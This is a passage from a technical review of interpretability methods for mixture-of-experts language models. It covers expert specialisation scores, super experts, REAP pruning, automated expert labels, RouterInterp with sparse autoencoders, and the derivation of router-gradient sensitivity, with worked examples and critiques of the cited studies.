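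The control probably also underestimates the noise in functional scores. The lens ranks tokens by how well their unembedding vectors match an expert's output, so the tokens promoted by one output tend to have similar vectors. The clusters also group tokens with similar vectors, so an output's top tokens will often fall into the same few clusters. Independent random draws don't reproduce this concentration. Shuffling outputs between the experts in a layer, while keeping each output's promoted tokens together, would give a fairer estimate.

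Comparing layers at a fixed number of clusters avoids the problem of resolution. At 5,000 clusters, functional specialisation is still much higher in the late layers. Some of that rise might reflect the lens becoming more accurate with depth, and Herbst and colleagues rely mainly on routing scores in early layers for this reason. Applying the same random rotation to every output before using the lens could check this. The experts would still write in different directions, but the promoted tokens would be arbitrary. If the scores stayed as high, they would show that the experts' outputs differ, but not that each expert promotes a meaningful set of tokens.

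The argument against broad domains depends on the coarse clusters being topics, but the published examples suggest that many are not. The example for 10 clusters contains word stems such as "analys" and "correl", the one for 50 contains three-digit numbers, and the one for 100 contains fragments in capital letters. Recognisable subjects, such as economics and computing, appear only in the examples for 1,000 clusters. An expert that promoted the whole vocabulary of economics might therefore score low with 10 clusters and high with 1,000, just as an expert with a narrow task would.

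Herbst and colleagues do find some experts that look like domain specialists, including one in layer 4 that mostly contributes in legal and patent documents and promotes words such as "inventor". The scores support the claim that late-layer experts promote different sets of tokens, but they don't show whether those sets correspond to tasks or subjects. Individual cases, such as the brace-closing expert, are better evidence that experts specialise by task than the trend across cluster sizes.

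### Single neurons in experts and in ordinary networks

Before studying whole experts, Herbst and colleagues compared the neurons inside them with those in ordinary feed-forward networks. They tested six mixture-of-experts models and six dense models, which have one feed-forward network per layer. For each of 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX subscripts and function calls in code, they trained small classifiers to recognise the concept from one to 64 neurons. A single neuron was often nearly enough in mixture-of-experts models, while dense models usually needed more. The gap was larger for mixture-of-experts models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. OLMoE also did better than a dense model from the same family with about as many parameters in total.

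Part of the gap may come from how they chose the neurons. They reported the best layer for a dense model but the best single expert for a mixture-of-experts model, out of 1,024 experts in OLMoE and 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They also tested each expert only on the tokens it received. With even routing, an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 310 of the 5,000 examples for a concept, and about 80 of those would be held back for testing. The best result from thousands of such small tests will be too high on average, and models with more experts have more chances to produce an inflated result.

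Filtering by expert can also make the task easier. The examples were originally balanced, but if 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are verbs, a classifier that always predicts "verb" gets an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.95. The comparison would be fairer if it used the best of an equal number of random groups of neurons in the dense models, tested on equally filtered examples.

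### Super experts

Some of the largest outputs in these models are unrelated to a subject or a narrow task. Su and colleagues looked for extreme outputs by recording the largest entry in each expert's output vector before the gate weight is applied. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top three experts reached 744, 540 and 430, and the fourth reached only 63.5. In Mixtral, one expert reached 5,600 and the next 302.

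They call an expert a super expert if it meets three conditions:

1. Its largest output entry is above the 99.5th percentile for the model.
2. That entry is more than a tenth of the model's maximum.
3. The expert is in one of the layers where "massive activations" form, meaning a few enormous entries in the hidden states that persist through nearly all later layers.

By this definition, Mixtral has one super expert, DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two, Qwen3-30B-A3B has three, and DeepSeek-R1 has ten out of its 15,677 experts. In the first three models, the super experts were the same before and after post-training.

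In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the extreme outputs begin with the first token of a text. In each of layers 1, 2 and 3, the router gives that token an exceptionally high score for one expert (numbers 68, 92 and 82 respectively), and each of these experts adds large values to the residual stream. In later layers, much of the attention then goes to the first token, whatever it is, which is therefore called an attention sink. When Su and colleagues removed the three experts, the massive activations disappeared and attention to the first token fell by around 90%.

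Besides raising perplexity, removing the three experts cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 90% to 42%. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, accuracy on harder maths problems fell from 88% to 1.4%, and the model usually repeated itself until it ran out of space. In DeepSeek-R1, removing the ten super experts cut accuracy on the harder problems from 97.6% to 4%, although perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. Removing random experts from the same layers made almost no difference.

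Activation frequency would not reveal this role, because the first token in a text of 2,048 tokens accounts for only 0.05% of an expert's possible uses. This may also be why load balancing doesn't prevent the role. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that routers give super experts high scores on attention sinks even in models trained with a balancing loss. The logit lens would also help little, because these experts are in the early layers, where the lens is least reliable, and they affect predictions through attention in later layers.

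An expert's average contribution size would probably reveal its role, but one large output could easily make the average misleading. With even routing, an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B processes 128 tokens of a 2,048-token text. One output vector with an entry of 744 adds at least 5.8 to the average norm of the expert's outputs, even if the other 127 are close to zero. Reporting the median and the maximum, or leaving out the first token, would separate that output from the expert's usual behaviour.

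Output size alone is not enough to identify a super expert. Su and colleagues also found experts with extreme outputs in the last layers, but those experts matter less because they don't create massive activations. The third condition in the definition excludes them.

### Contribution size as a pruning score

The most direct practical use of contribution size is in deciding which experts to delete to save memory. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score each expert by its average contribution over the tokens that the router sends to it:

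S_i = (1 / n_i) Σ g_i ‖E_i(h)‖

The sum covers only those n_i tokens. Calculating the score leaves the model frozen, although deleting the experts with the lowest scores does not.

REAP averages an expert's contribution over only the tokens it runs on, which can change which experts are kept. Suppose expert A runs on 400 of 1,000 tokens with an average contribution of 1, and expert B runs on 20 with an average contribution of 8. A's total contribution is 400 and B's is 160, so a score based on either totals or frequency would keep A. REAP scores A at 1 and B at 8, so it keeps B. This is meant to protect specialists that the router rarely chooses but that contribute a lot when chosen.

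Lasby and colleagues derive the score from what happens when expert j is gone and the router uses expert i instead, with gate weight g_i′. The size of the error from this substitution has an upper limit:

‖g_j E_j(h) − g_i′ E_i(h)‖ ≤ g_j (‖E_j(h)‖ + ‖E_i(h)‖)

The replacement varies from token to token, so they minimise the part that depends only on the deleted expert, g_j ‖E_j(h)‖. This limits the error on tokens that would have used expert j. The total error over a text also depends on how many such tokens there are, so ignoring frequency is a decision to protect rare uses and doesn't follow from the inequality.

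They compared REAP with deleting the least-used experts and with a score based on output length without the gate weight. These are the average scores on code-writing tests, out of 100, after deleting half of the experts in each layer:

| Model | No experts deleted | Chosen by frequency | Chosen by output length | Chosen by REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.8 | 45.2 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
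| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0 | 30.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6 | 1.0 | 58.0 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.1 | 5.6 | 48.7 | 62.4 |

Frequency therefore leaves out something important about experts' outputs, especially in the two largest models. But measuring outputs doesn't always help. When Lasby and colleagues deleted only a quarter of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, all three methods did about equally well on code. When they deleted half, frequency scored slightly higher than REAP on maths (86.5 against 85.7).

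*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) applies REAP one layer at a time and scores each layer using the outputs of the layers it has already pruned. This is sensible for compression, but the scores for later layers describe a partly pruned model. A study of the original model should compute all the scores from the same forward passes through the unmodified model.

### Large contributions from general machinery

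An expert can have a high REAP score on maths without specialising in it. Super experts produce extreme outputs on any text, and the "standing committee" that Wang and colleagues describe receives a large share of the routing weight in nearly every subject they tested. An expert could also be doing something required for all text, such as handling punctuation or adjusting the scale of the hidden state. Such experts may be essential, but their contribution isn't specific to maths.

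As with activation frequency, the remedy is to measure a reference set as well. Suppose one expert has an average contribution of 9 on maths and 9 on general text, and another has 3 on maths and 0.5 on general text. REAP calculated on maths alone ranks the first expert higher. But the ratio of maths to general text is 1 for the first expert and 6 for the second, so the second is a much better candidate for a maths specialist. These contributions are averaged only over the tokens each expert receives, so activation frequencies are still needed to show how often an expert contributes.

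Lasby and colleagues found indirect evidence that experts' contributions differ between kinds of text. When they used general web text to choose which experts to delete, performance on code collapsed, and several pruned models scored 0%. When they used code to choose, the same methods did far better on code. Some experts that seem dispensable on web text must matter for code. The result doesn't identify which ones, because they deleted many experts at once, and it doesn't show whether those experts matter only for code.

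## Whether one description fits one expert

The OLMoE expert that closes LaTeX braces is easy to describe in a few words, but two papers from 2026 disagree about whether most experts are. Herbst and colleagues argue that a typical expert performs one narrow task, which a short label can capture. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde argue that a typical expert handles many unrelated things, so an accurate description has to be a list.

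### Labels from an expert's strongest passages

Herbst and colleagues labelled experts automatically, using the language model Gemini 3 Flash both to write each label and to test it:

1. Take a random 32-token passage from each document in the Pile until there are 2 million tokens, or about 62,500 passages.
2. For each expert, rank the passages by its largest contribution to any one token (gate weight times output length) and keep the top 40.
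3. Show the model 20 of these, drawn at random, with the expert's tokens marked and a few of the tokens it promotes according to the logit lens.
4. Have the model write a label of 3 to 12 words.
5. Give the model the label, ten more of the expert's passages and ten passages from other experts in the same layer, and ask which of the 20 fit the label.

A label's score is its F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the accepted passages that belong to the expert, and recall is the share of the expert's passages that the model accepts.

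F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the model accepts nine of the expert's ten passages and one of the other ten, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. F1 drops sharply if either precision or recall is low. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, F1 is 0.18, although their mean is 0.55.

Herbst and colleagues labelled roughly a thousand experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9.

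A high score doesn't guarantee that a label is distinctive. In layer 1 of OLMoE, experts 7, 8 and 14 all have labels about the middles of words in proper nouns and technical terms. A label that fits all of an expert's passages and a quarter of those from the rest of the layer would still get an F1 of 0.89.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the label is right, either. The name-fragment expert in layer 9 is labelled as responding to names and places from non-Western cultures, and the label scored 0.88. But one of the expert's strongest passages is about the website GuruFocus.com, and Herbst and colleagues conclude in their own case study that the expert responds to patterns of letters.

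Of five low-scoring labels examined, three had perfect precision but recall of 0.3 or lower, because they were too narrow. The label for expert 10 in layer 15 of OLMoE described verbs of achievement and overcoming, which fits "evade" and "subvert" but not "pull", "call" or "raise", which the expert also predicts. Another expert's label described abbreviations, which fits the 11 of 20 passages that contained "i.e." but not the file paths, web addresses and ordinary words in the other nine.

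### The trigger-and-target test

Even if a label describes an expert's passages, the expert may not affect the model's predictions in the way the label suggests. To test whether it does, Herbst and colleagues chose 30 OLMoE experts at random, ten from each of three layers. They had Gemini write 20 new sentences for each expert from its label alone, then checked the sentences by hand. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the router should choose the expert, and a target word, which the expert should promote. For the role-playing-game expert, one sentence is about an elixir that restores 50 points of something, and the target is "mana".

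They ran the model on each sentence and ranked the layer's experts by how much each directly raised the score of the target word. This is the logit lens calculation for a single word, including the gate weight and an approximation of the model's final rescaling step. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. The control sentences were written for other experts in the layer, and in 80% of cases the router didn't choose the labelled expert on them.

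The router consistently chose the experts on sentences written for them, so the labels predict some of the inputs an expert receives. The other figures are less impressive. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so being in the top eight means little more than being chosen by the router. The 80% is also close to what any expert would score, since an OLMoE expert is inactive for 87.5% of tokens under even routing.

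Herbst and colleagues call this causal evidence, but they didn't remove any experts, so the test can't show whether the predictions would have changed without them. The test also uses only sentences that fit the label, so an expert with ten unrelated functions would pass if the label correctly described one of them.

### The superposed specialisation hypothesis

Lasy and colleagues observe that text contains far more fine-grained kinds of pattern than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many of them. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, the patterns that one expert handles are mostly unrelated. Lasy and colleagues describe one expert that responds both to instructions for the C compiler and to herbs and spices. If an expert's patterns were related, such as anatomy, diseases and surgical procedures, "medicine" would be a fair label.

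The name comes from superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting several features share neurons. Features that share neurons interfere with each other when both are present, so sharing works best for features that rarely occur together. Lasy and colleagues argue that the same applies to experts. Compiler instructions and spices almost never appear together, so one expert can learn a separate operation for each with little interference.

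Their second argument is that balancing the load over small batches leaves each expert with a piece of every subject. Qiu and colleagues found that this kind of balancing suppresses topic specialists. OLMoE's training batches contain 4 million tokens, so the argument applies to OLMoE only if the load-balancing loss was calculated on much smaller portions of each batch.

Evidence about individual neurons doesn't settle whether one description fits a whole expert. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found that networks which use a smaller share of their experts have neurons that are closer to representing one feature each. Herbst and colleagues build on this result when they treat the whole expert as one unit. But an OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, and even if each represented a single feature, those features could be unrelated. Herbst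 and colleagues also assume that the router sends each expert a coherent family of inputs, which Lasy and colleagues dispute.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To test their hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues needed a way to list the fine-grained features present in a token's hidden state. The hidden state's individual entries are hard to interpret because each one usually helps represent many features.

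A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. Its encoder turns the hidden state x into a much longer list of feature strengths a, keeps the s largest, and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder has one direction d_f for each feature and uses these to rebuild the hidden state:

a = TopK(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Σ a_f d_f

Training learns the matrix W_enc, the directions d_f, and the constant vectors b and c by minimising ‖x − x̂‖², the squared error of the reconstruction. Because the decoder can use only a few directions at a time, researchers hope that each direction will represent something recognisable.

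Suppose hidden states have two entries, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0) for injuries, (0, 1) for computer code and (−0.6, −0.8) for brand names. The hidden state (−1.2, −1.6) is twice the brand-name direction, so the autoencoder replaces two numbers that mean little on their own with the brand-name feature at a strength of 2.

For OLMoE, Lasy and colleagues trained autoencoders that turn 2,048 entries into 32,768 features, with only 32 active on any token. Training four of them, for four layers, took about two hours on one GPU. For gpt-oss-20b, they used existing public autoencoders with 131,072 features.

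Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found autoencoder features much easier to describe than individual neurons. But the autoencoder's reconstruction misses 22% of the variance in the hidden states in the last layer of OLMoE. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, also cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. The features are therefore one possible way to divide up what the model represents.

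The features contain much of the information that determines routing. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, simple classifiers that predicted the router's choice of experts from the features reached an average F1 of 0.73. Predictions from the token alone reached 0.30, and classifiers that used the largest hidden-state entries, as many as there were active features, reached 0.59. Layer 16 was an exception, where the raw entries did better, with 0.56 against 0.44 for the features.

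### RouterInterp step by step

RouterInterp is also the name of the method, which turns these features into a description of one expert.

The first step is to find the features that lead the router to choose the expert. For each token, Lasy and colleagues calculate a routing margin, which is the expert's router score minus the score it has to beat:

m_i = z_i − τ_i

Here τ_i is the kth highest score among the other experts. If k = 2 and the scores are 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.4, the second expert has a margin of 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, and the third has a margin of 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2. The router chooses an expert when its margin is positive.

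They then use a gradient to estimate how much the margin would fall if a feature were absent:

c_if = a_f × (d_f · ∇m_i)

Here ∇m_i is the gradient of the margin with respect to the hidden state. A feature gets a high score for an expert if its positive contributions to the margin are larger on tokens routed to that expert than on other tokens. Each feature can belong to only one expert, and only the 45 highest-scoring features are kept for each expert.

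The second step is to collect two sets of passages for each of these features. The feature is active in both sets, but the router chooses the expert in only one of them. Comparing the sets helps to show which contexts matter besides the feature itself.

Finally, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5) reads the passages, grouped by feature, and writes a single description, merging groups that show the same pattern and keeping the others separate. Lasy and colleagues picked expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b at random, and its description covers bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

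### How varied an expert's features are

Lasy and colleagues also measured how closely related an expert's features are. They took the 20 features that best predict each expert's selection, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. On average, an expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. An expert with a single domain should have all 20 in one cluster, they argue. If the features were assigned at random to 50 equal clusters, the expected number would be

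50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) = 16.6

The result is far from 1 but also clearly below 16.6, so experts are more coherent than random collections of features. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge this but count the result as evidence for their hypothesis.

The benchmark of 1 is strict. With 50 clusters, anatomy and surgery might well fall into different ones, so even a purely medical expert could occupy several. The count also gives all 20 features equal weight, so an expert would look varied even if five medical features accounted for most of its routing and the other 15 had little effect. The random benchmark is probably too high, because real clusters differ in size. If ten of the 50 clusters contained 60% of the features, for example, the random benchmark would be 14.4. Shuffling the actual features between experts would give a better estimate, and weighting each feature by its effect on routing would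 show whether an expert has one main role.

Ye and colleagues also conclude that individual experts respond to unrelated things, and that paths through several layers are easier to interpret. They traced 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that colons used in Python code, to introduce something and in clock times took visibly different paths. Athmaram and colleagues found that the three uses went to different experts in 26 of 32 layers.

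### Why the two papers' scores are not comparable

Lasy and colleagues tested their descriptions, and labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method, on the same passages. For each expert, they used 15 passages containing tokens that go to the expert and 85 in which the router never chooses it. A second language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged whether at least one marked token in each passage matched the description. The simplest alternative was a list of the 100 tokens that most often go to the expert, with no language model involved. These are the average F1 scores:

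| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

On OLMoE, the labels did worse than the list of tokens, and 19% of the labels scored zero because they were too narrow. Herbst and colleagues report much higher scores, above 0.8, but some of the gap comes from differences between the two tests.

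One is the mix of passages. If a share p of the passages belong to the expert, always answering "active" gives a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This strategy scores 0.67 in Herbst and colleagues' test, where p is 0.5, but only 0.26 in Lasy and colleagues' test, where p is 0.15. The mix also affects the scores of good labels. If a label leads the model to accept 90% of the expert's passages and 10% of the others in both tests, its F1 is 0.90 in the first and 0.73 in the second.

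The two papers also judge fit differently. Herbst and colleagues ask whether the marked tokens fit the label. Lasy and colleagues use a stricter prompt, instructing the model not to accept a passage just because it shares a topic or a word with the description. In a check on 150 examples, the model agreed with human raters 86% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This supports using the model as a judge under the stricter rule, but the two papers' results still aren't directly comparable.

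The scores in the table come from the same test, but they don't isolate the benefit of the autoencoders. Herbst and colleagues' prompt limits a label to 12 words, which leaves little room for a list, while RouterInterp descriptions have no such limit. Lasy and colleagues also gave a language model full passages without features or a word limit, and this scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. The increase from 0.42 to 0.49 is therefore a fairer estimate of what the features add.

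### Peak use and ordinary use

The most important difference between the tests is where the expert's passages come from. Herbst and colleagues write and test each label using an expert's top 40 passages out of about 62,500. These show what the expert does at its peak, which may be very different from the rest of the time. Lasy and colleagues test with passages that contain any token the expert receives.

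Paulo and colleagues found the same problem with autoencoder features. Labels based on the strongest examples were concise and specific but missed many weaker ones, and testing only on the strongest examples would have hidden this. Labels based on examples of all strengths covered more, but some were too broad to be useful. *DECODE* (2026) also samples across strengths, taking five examples from each quarter of a feature's range.

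Lasy and colleagues' comparison leaves open the option of describing experts with a wider sample and a longer label, because the full passages they tried without features were also top-ranked, by router score. This option would need neither gradients nor an autoencoder.

The role-playing-game expert in OLMoE shows why the range matters. Its label scored 0.82, but if the expert runs on anywhere near an eighth of all tokens, as load balancing encourages, most of those tokens can't be about games. Lasy and colleagues similarly point out that Spanish may be only a small part of what experts that prefer Spanish process, just as maths tokens were only 8% of the total for the "maths expert".

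The label might still be a reasonable summary if the expert adds almost nothing to those other tokens. One could check this by adding up the sizes of the expert's contributions over ordinary text and calculating what share comes from passages about games. This takes only forward passes and would help show whether Herbst and colleagues have found the experts' main functions or just their most conspicuous ones.

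Scores for individual experts also need caution because they depend on which passages are drawn. When van der Ben and colleagues repeated a similar test of autoencoder features with new random examples, consistent differences between features explained only 18% of the variation in scores in one model and 7% in another. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in the next about as much as chance would predict. Average scores varied much less between draws, so comparing methods over many experts is safer than ranking experts by how well their labels fit.

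### What RouterInterp costs

RouterInterp leaves the model it describes frozen, but it requires a trained autoencoder for every layer of interest and uses gradients to choose the features. These features can reveal uses of an expert that top-ranked passages miss, but the method is less simple than counting router choices and measuring outputs.

The gradients may be easier to do without than the autoencoders. Lasy and colleagues also selected the features whose average strength differs most between tokens that go to the expert and tokens that don't, which needs only forward passes. When they used the selected features to predict routing in gpt-oss-20b, this selection method came closest to the gradient method, and the gap closed as the number of features grew. They didn't test descriptions written from features chosen this way.

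## How gradient-based sensitivity is computed

Gradients measure how the loss responds to small changes inside the model, so they indicate whether an expert's output affects the model's predictions. Activation frequency measures only how often an expert runs, and contribution size measures only how much it changes the hidden state. Even a large change may have little effect on the predictions, because later layers may be insensitive to its direction.

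### From the loss to a score for each expert

The usual loss L for a language model is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with p = 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with p = 0.1 contributes 2.30. A sensitivity analysis runs a backward pass from this loss and records the gradients, but leaves the weights unchanged.

Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, scored Mixtral's experts this way. The software tracked gradients only for the router weights and ran a backward pass from the loss on each sequence. An expert's router-gradient score is the average absolute gradient over its row of router weights:

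G_e = (1/m) Σ |∂L/∂W_ej|

The sum runs over the m entries of the row (4,096 in Mixtral). A high score means small changes to the row can noticeably change the loss.

For any one token, a row affects the layer's output only through the router score z_e = W_e·h. The gradient for the row is therefore a single number times h, as Ahrac and colleagues also derive:

∂L/∂W_e = r_e h,  where r_e = ∂L/∂z_e

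All experts in the layer share the same h, so only r_e, the gradient for the router score, differs between them.

### The gradient for one token

Suppose the gate weights come from a softmax over the chosen experts, as in Mixtral. Let d be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output y. If y changes by a small vector δ, the loss changes by about d·δ.

The gate weights sum to one, so raising expert e's router score raises its own gate weight and lowers the others:

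∂g_e/∂z_e = g_e (1 − g_e)  and  ∂g_i/∂z_e = −g_i g_e for every other chosen expert i

Multiplying these changes by the experts' outputs and adding them up gives the change in the layer's output:

∂y/∂z_e = g_e E_e − g_e Σ g_i E_i = g_e (E_e − y)

The dot product with d is the gradient for the router score:

r_e = g_e d·(E_e − y)

*Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same formula in an analysis of reinforcement learning. The gradient is large when the expert has substantial gate weight and its output differs from the mixture in a direction that affects the loss. If all the chosen experts output the same vector, every gradient is zero, because shifting weight between them doesn't change the mixture.

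Take a token with two chosen experts, whose gate weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose d·E_1 = 1 and d·E_2 = −1, so the first expert's output pushes the loss up and the second's pushes it down. Then

d·y = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

r_1 = 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.48

r_2 = 0.4 × (−1 − 0.2) = −0.48

The two gradients sum to zero. This holds in general because the gate weights sum to one, so summing r_e over the chosen experts gives d·y − d·y = 0. With top-2 routing, both chosen experts therefore always have gradients of the same magnitude, g_1 g_2 |d·(E_1 − E_2)|.

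In Mixtral, a single token therefore can't show which of its two experts matters more. Experts' scores differ only over many tokens, because each expert is paired with different experts on different tokens. An expert's score thus depends partly on those pairings. When a model chooses eight experts per token, the gradients still sum to zero, but their magnitudes can differ.

### The gradient as an estimate of ablation

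Suppose expert e is removed and the gate weights of the other chosen experts are rescaled to sum to one. The new output is

y′ = (y − g_e E_e) / (1 − g_e)

Subtracting the original output gives

y′ − y = −g_e (E_e − y) / (1 − g_e)

To first order, the change in the loss is the dot product of this vector with d:

ΔL ≈ −r_e / (1 − g_e)

The router gradient is therefore closely related to an ablation. In the example, removing expert 1 changes the loss by about −0.48/0.4 = −1.2, and removing expert 2 changes it by about +0.48/0.6 = +0.8. Expert 1 was hurting the prediction and expert 2 was helping, but both have an absolute gradient of 0.48, because taking the absolute value removes the direction of the effect and leaving out the division by 1 − g_e removes the difference in size.

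That division matters most when one expert dominates. If the gate weights were 0.99 and 0.01, with the same values of d·E_1 and d·E_2, both gradients would have a magnitude of only 0.02. Removing the first expert would still change the loss by about −1.98, and removing the second by +0.02. In the extreme case, where a model picks one expert per token and rescales its gate weight to one, the router gradient from the prediction loss is always zero, even if the expert is essential.

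### Adding up over tokens

For a whole text, the gradient for a router row is the sum of r_e h over the text's tokens, divided by the number of tokens if the loss is an average. The router-gradient score takes absolute values after this sum, so contributions from different tokens can cancel. If an expert has gradients of +0.48 and −0.48 on two tokens with nearly identical hidden states, its score for the pair is close to zero.

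Text length affects the score for the same reason. If the signs vary at random, the sum grows only with the square root of the number of tokens, so dividing by the number of tokens makes the score about half as large for a text four times as long. Someone comparing long and short prompts could easily mistake this for a difference in what the experts do.

A hook on the router scores avoids both problems by recording r_e and g_e separately for each token, with the sign intact, during the same backward pass. Researchers can then estimate the ablation effect for each token and average it over the tokens the expert receives.

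### First-order importance

Using one gradient to estimate the effect of removing part of a network predates current mixture-of-experts models. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) scored parts of an image network by the absolute value of an activation times its gradient. This score is called first-order or Taylor importance because it keeps only the first-order term of a Taylor expansion of the loss.

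Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression*, apply it to whole experts. They treat removal as setting the expert's output to zero without rescaling the other gate weights, which gives

ΔL ≈ −g_e d·E_e

This version keeps the sign. It also works for shared experts, which have no row in the router and therefore no router-gradient score. The two kinds of removal give different estimates for the two-expert token:

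| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate weight | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Router gradient | +0.48 | −0.48 |
| Estimated loss change, other gate weight rescaled | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| Estimated loss change, other gate weight unchanged | −0.6 | +0.4 |

If two experts write identical vectors, removing one and rescaling the other leaves the output unchanged, but removing one without rescaling shrinks it. Both estimates are valid, but they describe different interventions, so each should be tested using the intervention it describes.

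Ding and colleagues compared their estimate with the effect of actually removing experts from Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and found a correlation of 0.959. This strongly supports the approximation, at least for removal without rescaling in that model. Removing some experts lowered the loss, so the sign of the estimate is worth keeping. Within a layer, the size of the raw gradients had no meaningful relation to the effect of removal, so multiplying the gradient by the expert's output makes a large difference.

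A first-order estimate also assumes that the harm from removing several experts is the sum of the harms from removing each one alone. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) shows that linearising the pruning problem around one mixture of experts reduces it to ranking experts by fixed scores, which stay the same whatever else is removed. The assumption fails when two experts can substitute for each other, because removing either one does little harm but removing both does a lot.

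### Experts that the router did not choose

Under Mixtral's convention, an expert outside the top k has no effect on the output for that token, so its router gradient is exactly zero. In a model such as OLMoE, which applies the softmax to every expert's score without rescaling afterwards, the same derivation gives

r_e = g_e d·(E_e − y) for chosen experts  and  r_e = −p_e d·y for the others

Here p_e is the probability the softmax gives to an expert that doesn't run. Raising that expert's score takes probability away from the chosen experts and shrinks the layer's output. The gradient measures the effect of this shrinkage, and the formula doesn't include the unchosen expert's output.

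Suppose the two experts in the example had softmax probabilities of 0.48 and 0.32, with the remaining 0.2 spread over experts that didn't run. If d·E_1 and d·E_2 stay the same, d·y is 0.16. The gradients for the two chosen experts are then +0.403 and −0.371, and those for the unchosen experts total −0.032. The gradients still sum to zero, but those for the two chosen experts no longer have equal magnitudes. An expert can also get a nonzero score on text for which it never ran, so scores from OLMoE and Mixtral aren't directly comparable.

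### Why switching experts breaks the estimate

When an expert becomes unavailable, the router usually selects another in its place. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the resulting change in a layer's output into the loss of the removed expert's contribution, the rescaling of the remaining gate weights, and the replacement expert's contribution. The gradient from the original forward pass can't account for the replacement's contribution because that expert didn't run.

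*Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the new gate weights. If g_r is the replacement's weight on the same scale as the originals, each remaining gate weight becomes

g_i / (1 − g_e + g_r)

Suppose a third expert has g_r = 0.3 and d·E_3 = 0.5. Removing expert 1 gives experts 2 and 3 gate weights of 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. The estimated change in the loss is then −0.56, less than half the −1.2 estimated from the router gradient.

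Averaging over many tokens seems to reduce this problem. Liu and colleagues ranked experts by how much removing them changes the layer's output, both with and without rerouting. In four models, the two rankings mostly agreed on about 95% of the experts to prune, and the lowest overlap was around 85%. *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning* reports a correlation above 0.98 between scores with and without the replacement expert's output. But both comparisons measure only the size of the change in the output. Two changes of the same size can have opposite effects on the loss, so these results are weaker evidence about whether a loss estimate would remain accurate under rerouting.

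The underlying problem is that top-k routing is discontinuous. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, show that the layer's output changes smoothly while the chosen experts stay the same, but can jump when a chosen expert's score ties with an unchosen one's. Exact ties are so rare that a gradient exists for practically every token, but it describes only how the output changes before a tie.

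In the three-expert example, expert 1's score can fall by 0.69 before it ties with expert 3. At that boundary, the router switches from expert 1 to expert 3 and d·y jumps from −0.14 to −0.36, which the original gradient does not predict. Removing an expert always crosses such a boundary if the router then picks a replacement.

A change in one layer's output alters the hidden states that later routers receive, so those routers may switch experts too. The backward pass holds all their expert selections fixed when it computes d.

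### The loss decides what "sensitive" means

The gradient depends on the choice of loss as well as on the expert. The loss over a user's prompt measures how well the model predicts the user's words. An expert that affects whether the model refuses a request may have little effect on that loss. To find such experts, one could instead compute the loss over the words of a refusal, or use the difference in log-probability between refusing and complying.

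An analysis of specialisation should normally leave the load-balancing term out of the loss. If the software adds this term to the loss it reports, the router-gradient score will mix an expert's effect on predictions with its effect on balance. Ahrac and colleagues show that the balancing loss sends a gradient to every router row on every token, including the rows of experts that weren't chosen. *Layerwise Recurrent Router for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) measures the balancing part of the router gradient separately during training, and finds that in an ordinary linear router it is high at first and generally low later.

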